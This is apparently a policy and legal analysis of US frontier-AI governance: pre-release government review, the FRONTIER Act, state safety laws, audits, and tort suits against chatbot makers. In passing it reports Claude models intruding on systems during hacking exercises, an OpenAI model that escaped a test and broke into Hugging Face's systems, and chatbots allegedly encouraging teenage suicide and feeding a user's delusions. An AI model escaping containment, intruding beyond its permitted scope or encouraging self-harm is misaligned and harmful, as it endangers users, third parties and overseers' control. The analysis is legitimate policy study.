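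The limited preview lasted at least 12 days, which is very short by the standards of aviation or medicine. OpenAI told the public why the wide launch was late, but the government did not publish the standard it applied or what it learned, so outsiders cannot judge whether the delay made anyone safer.

OpenAI was legally free to refuse. The Center for American Progress argues that the company must have noticed what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. The timing supports that reading, although the source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the export order. A company that depends on the government's goodwill can find it hard to refuse a request.

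### The task force and the accord

On October 4 Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that on October 15 the task force adopted a charter that gives it until February 12, 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. It agreed to commission a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control over models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memo against Anthropic, will design a system for companies to report breaches and jailbreaks. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

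According to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, officials expect the industry to mainly manage its own risks. Clayton has compared the plan to early aviation, recalling in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* that the government promoted flying and safety at the same time. That history supports stricter rules than he has proposed, because the 1926 law that promoted commercial aviation also required the government to certify aircraft and license pilots.

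The chief executives of several AI companies also signed an accord with the administration in September, which Trump has called "morally binding". On December 3 officials met six of the companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, to set dates for carrying it out. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to form internal safety-monitoring teams and hire external auditors by December 31. Each company will also aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance by January 31. None of these commitments requires a company to wait for government permission before a release.

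### Anthropic's proposal

A statute could replace these informal arrangements. Amodei's June 2026 plan would apply to a model only if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations and its developer either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. A start-up with $100 million in revenue and a $300 million research budget could train a model with three times that much computing and stay exempt. The plan's computing threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's.

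Computing power is easy to measure, and a company knows in advance how much it will use. But Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* calls it a way to screen models rather than a definition of risk. Better methods let developers build equally capable models with less computing, and a little extra training can give a finished model new abilities. The article recommends combining a computing threshold with tests for dangerous abilities and checks after major changes.

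Under Anthropic's plan, developers would test their own models, publish summaries and hire at least one independent evaluator. The government could block or deter the release of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. The plan allows for a lighter system at first and includes safeguards against misuse of the blocking power. It would let Congress override state safety laws only with a federal law at least as strong.

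The draft bill that followed in October set a much higher bar for blocking a release by requiring that the danger be imminent. This protects companies from arbitrary orders, but it could also leave officials powerless when a model looks dangerous and nobody can show that harm is imminent.

### OpenAI's proposal and the bills in Congress

OpenAI published its own plan on the day Trump signed the order. The plan would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, but CAISI could not block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) concludes that CAISI's staffing would limit the strength of the requirement.

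An evaluator without a veto could still be useful. Its findings could warn customers and lead officials to use other powers, such as export controls. A company that ignored a bad result would also have more trouble persuading a court that it had been careful. But these responses would come too late if a model caused irreversible harm in its first week.

Khan's main concern is that working state laws could disappear before the federal system is ready to replace them. OpenAI's plan would turn state safety laws into a federal law and then override the states. Congress could do that in a single vote, while CAISI might need years to develop the tests. Congress could avoid the gap by delaying the override until CAISI has published its methods.

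Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a stricter bill on November 10. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that their American AI Security Act would make developers give the NSA access to covered models before release and after substantial modifications. The NSA would check whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. As in OpenAI's plan, a company could go ahead if the government missed the deadline. That rule prevents officials from blocking a model by doing nothing, but it gives companies a reason to submit models when reviewers are busiest.

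The Center for American Progress would let the president temporarily restrict a model. The government would have to disclose the restriction, and courts would have to be able to review it. Congress could perhaps override it as well. The Center counts the FRONTIER Act and another recent bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these issues.

### China's filing rules

China already has something close to compulsory approval. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public a generative AI service that can influence public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Officially this is a filing, but in practice companies wait for the agency to accept it before they launch.

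Under the technical standard for the assessment, a model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of test questions and refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden ones. Many of the questions concern political content. The agency had registered 346 services by March 2025, so a government with a fixed test can process many models. But it is much easier to check for forbidden sentences than to find out whether a model could help start an epidemic. The rules also exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in China.

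### An example with invented numbers

Even a good test misses some dangerous models and flags some safe ones. Suppose developers want to release 100 models, of which 2 are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of the dangerous models but also flags 10% of the safe ones. On average, it stops 1.8 dangerous models (90% of 2) and delays 9.8 safe ones (10% of 98), or about 5.4 delays for each dangerous model stopped. The test is worthwhile only if the benefit of stopping one dangerous model outweighs the harm of those 5.4 delays. Only about one in six flagged models is dangerous (1.8 of 11.6).

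The result depends heavily on how common dangerous models are:

| Dangerous models per 100 | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models delayed | Delays per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 9.99 | 111 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 9.8 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 1 |

Two people can therefore agree about how accurate the test is and still disagree about whether to require it.

Suppose each delay costs the developer and its customers $50 million. If 2 in 100 models are dangerous, catching one must prevent more than about $272 million in harm for the test to be worthwhile. The test easily meets that threshold if every dangerous model would cause $1 billion in damage. If only one in ten would, catching a dangerous model prevents $100 million in damage on average, and the test costs more than it saves. For a model that could help kill millions of people, even a small chance of disaster would justify many delays.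 This is a reason to limit approval to catastrophic risks and leave smaller harms to other laws.

A second test would mean fewer long delays for safe models. If reviewers retest only the 11.6 flagged models, and the second test is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first test's, they stop 1.62 dangerous models and 0.98 safe ones. That is about 0.6 long delays for each dangerous model stopped. The other flagged safe models wait only for the retest, but 0.18 more dangerous models get through than with one test. Real tests might do worse, because similar tests may misjudge the same models.

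### Whether anyone can write the standard

Aviation regulators can estimate how often a part will fail, but Khan argues that nobody has an accepted way to measure loss of control or how much AI speeds up AI research, both of which are central to OpenAI's plan. Even tests of hacking and weapons knowledge lack agreed methods. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would develop the missing methods with the companies it evaluates. Vague terms can also go undefined for years. Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, and four years later there is still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report.

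Regulators can start approving models before they have a standard for every risk. The Commerce Department certified its first aircraft type in 1927, decades before regulators adopted the one-in-a-billion rule. Hacking is the best place to start with AI, because the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks already provide a test. A law could require companies to get approval based on a model's hacking ability. For loss of control, it could require them only to publish their results until better tests exist.

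A hacking standard would still involve difficult choices. The institute tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards off, but customers get the model with them on, so a regulator would have to decide how often the safeguards may fail. Lawmakers could set the acceptable failure rate themselves or tell an agency how to choose it. Otherwise officials would decide case by case, as they apparently did with GPT-5.6.

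### Secrecy and favoritism

Officials who can delay a product can use that power to favor their allies. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or holds back a company's model while letting a competitor in which the president's family has invested go ahead. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, expects that any regulatory choke point will eventually become a political tool. Both groups are describing possible abuses, but a federal judge has already found that Pentagon officials unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing them.

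There is some evidence on the other side, since the government sought limits on models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and the reason reported for the OpenAI request was the model's ability. Some secrecy also makes sense, because developers who knew the exact test questions could train a model to pass them, and a published hacking benchmark could help foreign spies. But these reasons justify hiding the tests, not the procedure. One critic quoted by The Daily Signal accepts that the government may need to classify the benchmark but sees "no good reason to hide how the program works". The White House could keep the questions secret and still publish the deadlines, the criteria for trusted partners and the names of the officials who decide.

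The James Madison Institute prefers voluntary testing. It cites a proposal by Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier that developers give CAISI access to models with new abilities a few weeks before release. This would require no new law and give the government time to prepare. But the delay of GPT-5.6 began with a voluntary request, so an informal system can also hold up releases. A company that loses its license can at least demand reasons and go to court.

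### Whether established companies gain

Secrecy may also help the largest developers. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organizations asked the White House to publish the framework. Smaller and open-source companies were mostly absent from the private briefings, according to The Next Web's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). The administration could answer that most small developers will never build a covered model, but a company close to the threshold needs to know the rules before it plans its next model.

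A compulsory system could create a similar problem even if its rules were public. OpenAI says a federal framework should not lock in today's industry structure, but Khan compares the required audits and evaluations to a tollbooth at the entrance to the frontier. Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds would exempt most new companies until they are large. For companies above the thresholds, the government could pay for the tests, so that the cost would not depend on a company's size. Khan also suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors, since there are only about five frontier developers.

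### Limits in administrative and constitutional law

The president alone could not turn the voluntary review into compulsory licensing. Just Security argues that the administration would need authority from an existing statute or a new act of Congress, and that courts would quickly block a permit system without it. The Supreme Court requires clear permission from Congress before an agency decides questions of vast economic and political importance. Since 2024, judges have also stopped deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. A licensing system based on old export laws would face both problems.

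Under a statute, an agency would normally have to publish its proposed rules, take comments and explain its final choices. This takes time, and AI tests may need updating every few months, so Congress could put the general standard in the law and allow faster changes to the technical tests. Khan notes that OpenAI's plan leaves out this process, although public comment would make it harder for companies to shape the rules in private.

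The First Amendment sets a further limit if releasing a model counts as speech, which courts have not settled. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state system for approving films before they were shown. It held that a censor must act quickly, go to court itself to stop a film, and allow a prompt decision by a judge. An AI law could meet similar conditions with clear criteria, a short deadline and quick access to a court. The 30-day limit in Gottheimer's bill would help, though a 60-day wait might be harder to defend.

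The outcome in court would also depend on what the government tests for. The government has more freedom to regulate what software does, such as whether a model can break into a hospital's network, but a rule about a model's political opinions would almost certainly fail. The Center for American Progress fears that officials could secretly make demands about those opinions as a condition of release, and a court might never find out if the reasons for decisions aren't published.

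A government request can be unconstitutional even if the government calls it voluntary. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The commission had no power to ban a book, but the Supreme Court ruled that its threats were unconstitutional. An AI developer asked to delay a model could make a similar argument if it could show both a threat and protected speech, and if it were willing to sue the officials who will review its next release.

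## Published safety plans and outside audits

Under a looser approach than government approval, a company writes and publishes its own safety plan and releases models when it chooses. It must report serious incidents, and the government can fine it for breaking its plan but not for writing a weak one.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California first tried a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), the bill would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and at least $100 million of computing to train. Developers would have had to submit safety plans, undergo yearly outside audits, be able to shut a model down completely, and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. If a developer failed to take that care and disaster followed, the state's attorney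 general could have sued for damages. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that a rule based on size and cost could overlook smaller models that were just as dangerous.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. It kept the safety plan but dropped the duty of care, the suits for damages, the audits and the shutdown requirement. The state can penalize a developer for hiding or ignoring its plan, but anyone harmed has to seek compensation under ordinary tort law.

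New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same pattern. The state rows below come mainly from the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the three laws.

| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. The safety plan is only for those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish and follow a safety plan, publish a report with each new model, report serious incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
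| New York, RAISE | Much the same | Much the same, but with 72 hours to report incidents and a filing on who owns the company | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Much the same | As in New York, plus independent audits | $3 million for later violations | Not yet in July 2026. The state's default date would be January 1, 2027 |
| European Union, AI Act | All providers of general-purpose models. The strictest duties normally start at 10^25 operations | Document the model and summarize its training data. For the largest models, also reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2, 2025, with fines possible from August 2, 2026 |

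The European law is stricter in its requirements as well as its fines. It requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce the risks, so a weak plan can be a violation even if the company follows it. The European Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Most of the leading American developers signed it in 2025, though Meta refused and xAI accepted only the safety chapter.

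Suppose a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue ignores its safety plan for 30 days. If California treats this as one violation, the maximum fine is $1 million, or 0.01% of revenue. The European maximum would be $300 million. California's fine could be larger if the state counted several violations, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the state laws set no clear daily cap.

### Enforcement so far

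There has been little time to enforce any of these laws except SB 53, under which no fines are publicly known. The first public accusation came in February 2026, when Fortune reported a claim by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had broken the law. The group said OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own safety plan required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied this, saying the plan required those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods, but admitted that the plan's wording was ambiguous.

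SB 53 gives California little power to make a company expand a thin safety plan. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls xAI's plan "barebones" but finds no realistic way for the state to demand more, because the plan covers the topics the statute lists.

The accord that several AI companies signed with the White House in September 2026 is weaker still, because no statute sets a penalty for breaking it.

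### The federal bills of June and July

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft on June 4, 2026. It would have written much of the state laws into federal law, added licensed auditors and suspended state rules on how companies develop models. After criticism, they split the draft into smaller bills. The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23.

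Details of the draft come from Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) and the Future of Privacy Forum. Details of the July bill come from its text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a safety plan | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
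| Who needs a government-licensed auditor | The same companies | Only those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| How often that auditor reports | Every six months | At least every six months |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Usual maximum fine | $1 million per violation per day | The same |
| State laws displaced | Any that specifically regulate the development of AI models | Those on catastrophic risk that require disclosure, audits or incident reports |
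| How long states are blocked | Three years | No end date |

At $1 million a day, the 30-day breach would cost up to $30 million under either version. Companies between the two thresholds in the July bill would need a yearly outside audit, but the auditor would not need a license and would check only whether the company followed its plan.

The July thresholds leave a gap because they cover only companies that exceed both the revenue and spending figures. A start-up that spent $5 billion training a model for its own research but earned almost nothing would need neither a safety plan nor an audit. Anthropic's plan would cover that start-up, since either high revenue or high spending is enough.

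The suspension of state law drew the most opposition. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze. Bullock called the June draft the best federal framework yet but judged it harmful overall because of the freeze. He expected courts to judge a state law by its practical effect rather than its label. A rule on how companies may offer chatbots to children could then be blocked if companies could obey it only by training the model differently. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that Trahan's own office said the draft would displace a California law that makes developers summarize their training data.

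The July bill displaces fewer laws but does so permanently. Keith reports that at a panel in December, the Utah lawmaker Doug Fiefia criticized the bill's three-year preemption, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". That limit was in the June draft, and the July text has none. The July text bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new" obligations on developers, which a court might read as sparing existing laws. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

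The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and a December floor vote. Instead, Trahan published an outline of a new version on November 19 that would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one. Lau and colleagues add that the new version would expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Trahan had not released the full text by late November. Any bill the current Congress has not passed when it ends on January 3, 2027, must start again.

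### Regulating the company instead of each model

The state laws and the FRONTIER Act cover companies based on a model's training, but most of their duties apply to the company as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on the company too, for example on whether it spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

They argue that the amount of computing used in training is becoming a poor guide to danger. In September 2024, the month of Newsom's veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and programming. SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. Models of this kind also improve when they spend more computing on a question, which doesn't count toward a training threshold. Training computing is itself hard to count. A developer might restart a failed run from an earlier point, or use one model to write training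 material for another, and a law would have to specify how much of that work to include.

Some dangers do not come from any single model. A spy could steal a training method, an employee could sabotage the system that monitors other systems, or a company could use a powerful model internally and never release it. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare a frontier developer to a bank, which can become unsafe overnight through bad management. It makes sense for drug regulators to approve each product because a pill does not change after it leaves the factory. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* (June 2026), Ball adds that future models may change daily or differ for every user, in which case approving one version would mean little.

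A company could try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing its budget among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labor law already treat related firms as one, and the FRONTIER Act likewise counts a developer's affiliates. They admit they have no very good answer for small companies. If dangerous abilities become cheap, rules for the largest spenders will miss many of the people who have them. Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend investing heavily in defending critical infrastructure. Company-based rules would then mostly provide early warning of new dangers.

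### From an auditor's license to a failed audit

The July bill's licensed auditors are called independent verification organizations. If the bill became law on January 1, 2027, the Commerce Department would have 180 days, until the end of June, to write the licensing rules.

An organization that wanted a license would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it would check that a company had fixed a problem. It would also have to show that it was independent of the AI industry. If Commerce licensed the first organization on October 1, 2027, the largest developers would have until October 1, 2028, to hire an auditor. The first report might not arrive until April 1, 2029.

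That is a long wait, because states would lose their powers on the first day. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), lists this as one of its main objections. Companies would also have a year to publish their first federal safety plans, so for some months California might be unable to enforce its own requirement before the federal one began. Congress could fix this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement takes effect.

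Once hired, the auditor would see the company's unredacted records and could question its staff. The company could impose security rules to protect its secrets, but the auditor would have to report any limit on what it could examine. Suppose its report of April 1 concludes that the company's safeguards against helping to make biological weapons are too weak. The next steps would be:

1. The auditor sends the report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time.
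2. By April 15, the company explains in writing how it will fix the problem.
3. By April 22, the auditor gives a signed opinion on whether the fix is good enough.
4. By May 1, the company sends that opinion to Commerce and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

If the auditor still considers the safeguards too weak and finds an imminent risk of catastrophe, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend the model for up to 45 days, then for renewable 90-day periods. Defying such an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring ten years in prison.

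If the danger is serious but not imminent, the government can fine the company for breaking its own plan or for lying about the fix, but the bill sets no fine for following an inadequate plan. Bullock criticized the June draft for leaving unclear what would happen to a company with inadequate safeguards, and the July bill fully resolves this only for emergencies. Commerce could order another assessment or tighten the minimum requirements for all safety plans, but tightening them would take months. A deadline for carrying out the auditor's recommendations, with a right of appeal, would be simpler.

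The same part of the bill would limit the government. Federal officials could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through emergency orders, and they would have to publish their reasons for each final order. A company could go to court over an order like the one against Anthropic in June if officials had based it on that risk. Officials could still try to avoid the limit by giving a different reason, such as foreign spying.

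### Companies that set their own standard

Ball concedes that auditors would at first mostly check companies against rules the companies wrote. He replies that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent safety standard, and that the leading developers are currently best placed to try. Auditors working inside several companies would learn which practices succeed, and a common standard could follow in a few years. Ball wrote this shortly before joining OpenAI and is affiliated with Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification organizations, so he has a stake in the idea.

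A law that punishes broken promises also gives companies a reason to promise little. A promise of "appropriate testing" is much harder to break than a commitment to ten specific tests. The July bill partly corrects this by letting Commerce set minimum requirements for safety plans. But it also lets a company weaken its plan and wait up to 30 days to publish its reasons.

The bill also holds the largest developers to a standard they do not choose. The auditor must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes, even though many of the people harmed might get none of the benefits. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that developers, who profit from a release, would make this calculation first and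 could release the model before any auditor disagreed.

### Auditors who depend on their clients

Under the Illinois law and the July bill, each company chooses and pays its auditor. Bullock expects this to lower standards in Illinois, as auditors compete to cause their customers the least trouble. Financial auditing has had the same problem. The auditing firm Arthur Andersen approved the books of Enron, an energy company that paid it large fees, until Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress then created a public board to inspect auditors.

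The July bill has a stronger defense than the Illinois law. An auditor would lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate protection, unless it had already reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix. This gives a cautious auditor a good reason to report weaknesses in writing. The license would matter more because the bill protects licensed auditors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

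Auditors would still find it difficult to stay independent in such a small market. With only about five leading developers, an auditor that loses one client might lose a fifth of its business. The government could assign auditors and pay them from a fee on developers, so that no company could dismiss an auditor for criticizing it.

The government could also do the audits itself. Ball doubts that it could match private salaries or buy computing power quickly enough, and he thinks foreign governments would trust a private body more. His first point is persuasive for specialized tests but less so for checking whether a company kept its promises, which requires access and persistence more than rare technical skill. Ball also suggests that certification could be optional, with rewards such as government contracts or a safe harbor from some lawsuits.

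### The limits of disclosure

Although a published plan does not stop a model from helping a terrorist, and an incident report comes after the incident, both can prevent later harm because other companies can check for the same flaw and officials can learn what to regulate. Bullock's main argument for a federal law is that the government will need experienced staff if AI becomes a grave security threat, and it cannot train them in the middle of a crisis.

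The value of incident reports depends on what counts as an incident. The state laws generally require actual harm, such as an injury or a loss of property, while the federal texts also cover loss of control that causes no harm. The July bill might therefore have covered the intrusions by Claude models during hacking exercises even if the targets had lost nothing. But its 72-hour reporting deadline starts only when a company has good reason to believe that an incident happened, so a company that never searched its records would face no deadline. Anthropic discovered one of its four cases, which happened in January, months later.

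Employees may notice what a company overlooks or hides. California's law protects some whistleblowers, and the June draft would have protected those who reported a violation of federal law. Bullock considers the draft's protection too narrow, because a company can create a serious danger without breaking any law. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the July bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations of the new rules.

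## How lawsuits discipline an AI company

A tort suit can change an AI company's behavior even if it never reaches a jury. Defending it costs money, a judge may order the company to hand over internal documents, and managers may alter the product to avoid the next suit.

The injured person, called the plaintiff, normally has to show that the company owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the injury, and that the law compensates that kind of injury. In a product liability case, the plaintiff has to show that the product was defective rather than that the company breached a duty. The best-known cases against AI developers so far concern chatbots and suicide.

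### Garcia and Raine

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after forming an intense bond with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users create fictional characters and talk to them. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had rehired the founders, for negligence, product liability and deceptive trade practices. The suit alleged that the platform lacked proper safeguards and responded inadequately when Sewell expressed thoughts of self-harm (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). Google said that Character.AI was a separate company whose models Google had never designed or managed (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens*). A federal judge refused to dismiss the case in May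 2025. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle it and four similar cases on undisclosed terms.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide the following year. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged Adam and told him about methods, that its design was defective, and that OpenAI failed to warn families of known dangers. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

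In January 2026 a San Francisco judge joined Raine with similar suits so that the cases could share evidence and legal rulings. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) counts 12, while the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13. None of the cases below has produced a verdict.

| Case | Filed | Main allegation | Status in early December 2026 |
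|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | October 2024 | A chatbot's design contributed to a 14-year-old's suicide | Settled in January 2026 |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | August 2025 | ChatGPT encouraged a 16-year-old's suicide | Pending in the San Francisco group |
| Estate of Suzanne Adams | December 2025 | ChatGPT fed the delusions of her son, who killed her | Pending in the San Francisco group |
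| Estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, her son | December 2025 | The same delusions led to his suicide | Pending in federal court |
| Florida's suit | June 2026 | Concerns similar to those of the eight states | Pending |
| Eight states' suits | October 2026 | OpenAI made false claims of safety and misused children's data | Pending in eight state courts |

### Duty of care

A company owes a duty of reasonable care to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk of physical injury or property damage. The duty can extend to people who never used the product, such as Suzanne Adams. Her son killed her in August 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT's replies had supported his belief that she was spying on him.

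The duty is much narrower for financial loss and emotional distress. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan imagines an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer because its developer was careless, and a chatbot that distresses a child with sexual conversation. A person who did either could face a lawsuit or prosecution. But under existing negligence law the developer would owe no duty in either case, and the AI itself cannot be sued. Ramakrishnan wants courts to require developers to take care that their models do not do anything that would be a crime or intentional tort if a person did it.

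Product liability has a similar limit in some states. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, which takes the defense side, cites a December 2025 ruling on online gambling. A federal judge dismissed claims that DraftKings had designed its service to be addictive, because New York law requires a physical injury.

### The Hand formula

Judges have a well-known formula for reasonable care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was away, and it sank. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). An owner who skips the precaution is negligent if:

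**B < P × L**

If a precaution only reduces the risk, P is the size of the reduction.

Suppose a chatbot has 5 million users under 18 and each year contributes to the suicide of one in a million of them, or five deaths. (All the numbers are invented.) A filter that detects talk of suicide and directs the user to a crisis line would prevent four of the five. It would cost $15 million a year, including the value of harmless conversations it interrupts. If a court values each death at $10 million, the filter prevents $40 million in losses, so the company is negligent if it leaves the filter out. Paying staff to review every flagged conversation might prevent the fifth death, but it would cost $25 million to avoid a $10 million loss. Under the formula, the company isn't negligent if it skips this review, so the fifth family would recover nothing for negligence. Under strict liability, the company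 would have to pay that family.

The result depends on how often the chatbot contributes to a death, which outsiders can't easily check. If the chatbot contributes to only one death per 5 million users, the same filter prevents 0.8 deaths a year, worth $8 million, and the company may leave it out.

Even a clearly negligent company may find it cheaper to do nothing. If only one in four families sues and wins, a company that leaves out the filter pays about $10 million a year in damages, less than the $15 million the filter costs. Punitive damages can close that gap, and Weil wants courts to use them more widely.

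Jurors do not have to do this arithmetic. Under California's standard instruction, they decide only what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same situation. Industry custom is good evidence of that, but it isn't conclusive. In 1932 a court found a tugboat's owner negligent for not having a working radio receiver aboard, although most tugs had none, because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo lost. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, infer that voluntary standards can already carry legal weight in American courts. For example, a developer that ignores the government's AI Risk Management Framework might have to explain why, even if its competitors ignore it too.

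Some families also rely on criminal law. Four of the first eight San Francisco cases allege that OpenAI broke a California statute against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. Proving a violation could help the families prove negligence, but the word "deliberately" makes this difficult because they would have to connect a machine's words to a person's intention.

### Whether software is a product

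Product liability can spare plaintiffs some of this work. They can sue over a defective design or a missing warning, and in some states they don't have to prove carelessness. But product liability covers products, not services, and OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its court filings. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that this label will decide the product claims if the court accepts it.

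The judge in Garcia treated the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned specific design features, according to National Law Review. Mondaq describes the question of whether the chatbot is a product as still open in that case. The ruling was preliminary, and the case settled before trial or appeal. Ramakrishnan finds that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product.

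Product law also generally covers only what a company sells or distributes. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 had escaped from a test. Victims of an accident like that would probably have to sue for negligence.

### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects websites from most suits over what other people post. The protection fits chatbots poorly because they generate their own replies. Courts have also narrowed it in social media cases, where they still block claims about users' posts but have allowed claims about a platform's own design or its failure to warn. Families suing AI companies therefore focus on features such as a chatbot's memory, its imitation of human emotion and its tendency to agree with the user. According to National Law Review, a Section 230 defense is highly unlikely to succeed.

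The First Amendment may be a bigger obstacle. Character.AI argued that its users have a right to receive the chatbot's words as protected speech. The judge in Garcia let the company assert its users' rights but was not prepared to hold that the output was speech. If a higher court held that it was, many of these suits would become much harder to win. Plaintiffs would answer that they object to the chatbot's design, not to any opinion it expresses. The two are hard to separate in a chatbot, because a dangerous design does its harm through the words the chatbot produces.

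### Causation and the user's misuse

OpenAI's defense in Raine depends heavily on causation. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, OpenAI said in its filing that Adam told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began at 11, that people he turned to had ignored him, and that a medication was making him worse. A jury would have to decide whether he would have died without the chatbot.

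The families in these cases at least have chat records of the model's replies, but a victim of AI-assisted hacking may have no comparable evidence. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that if a thief uses a model to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved.

OpenAI also argues that Adam misused ChatGPT, because its terms of service forbid asking for advice about suicide. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replies that Adam used ChatGPT as OpenAI had programmed it to work. The terms are a weak defense if the company knew that teenagers in distress would break them. They are even weaker against someone like Adams, who took no part in the conversations with ChatGPT.

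When someone uses a model to hurt another person, the developer can usually avoid liability only if the misuse was unforeseeable. AI companies have warned about misuse so often that it is harder for them to argue they couldn't foresee it. Courts could still refuse to hold them responsible, as some did with gunmakers. In May 2026 the family of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped the gunman plan the attack.

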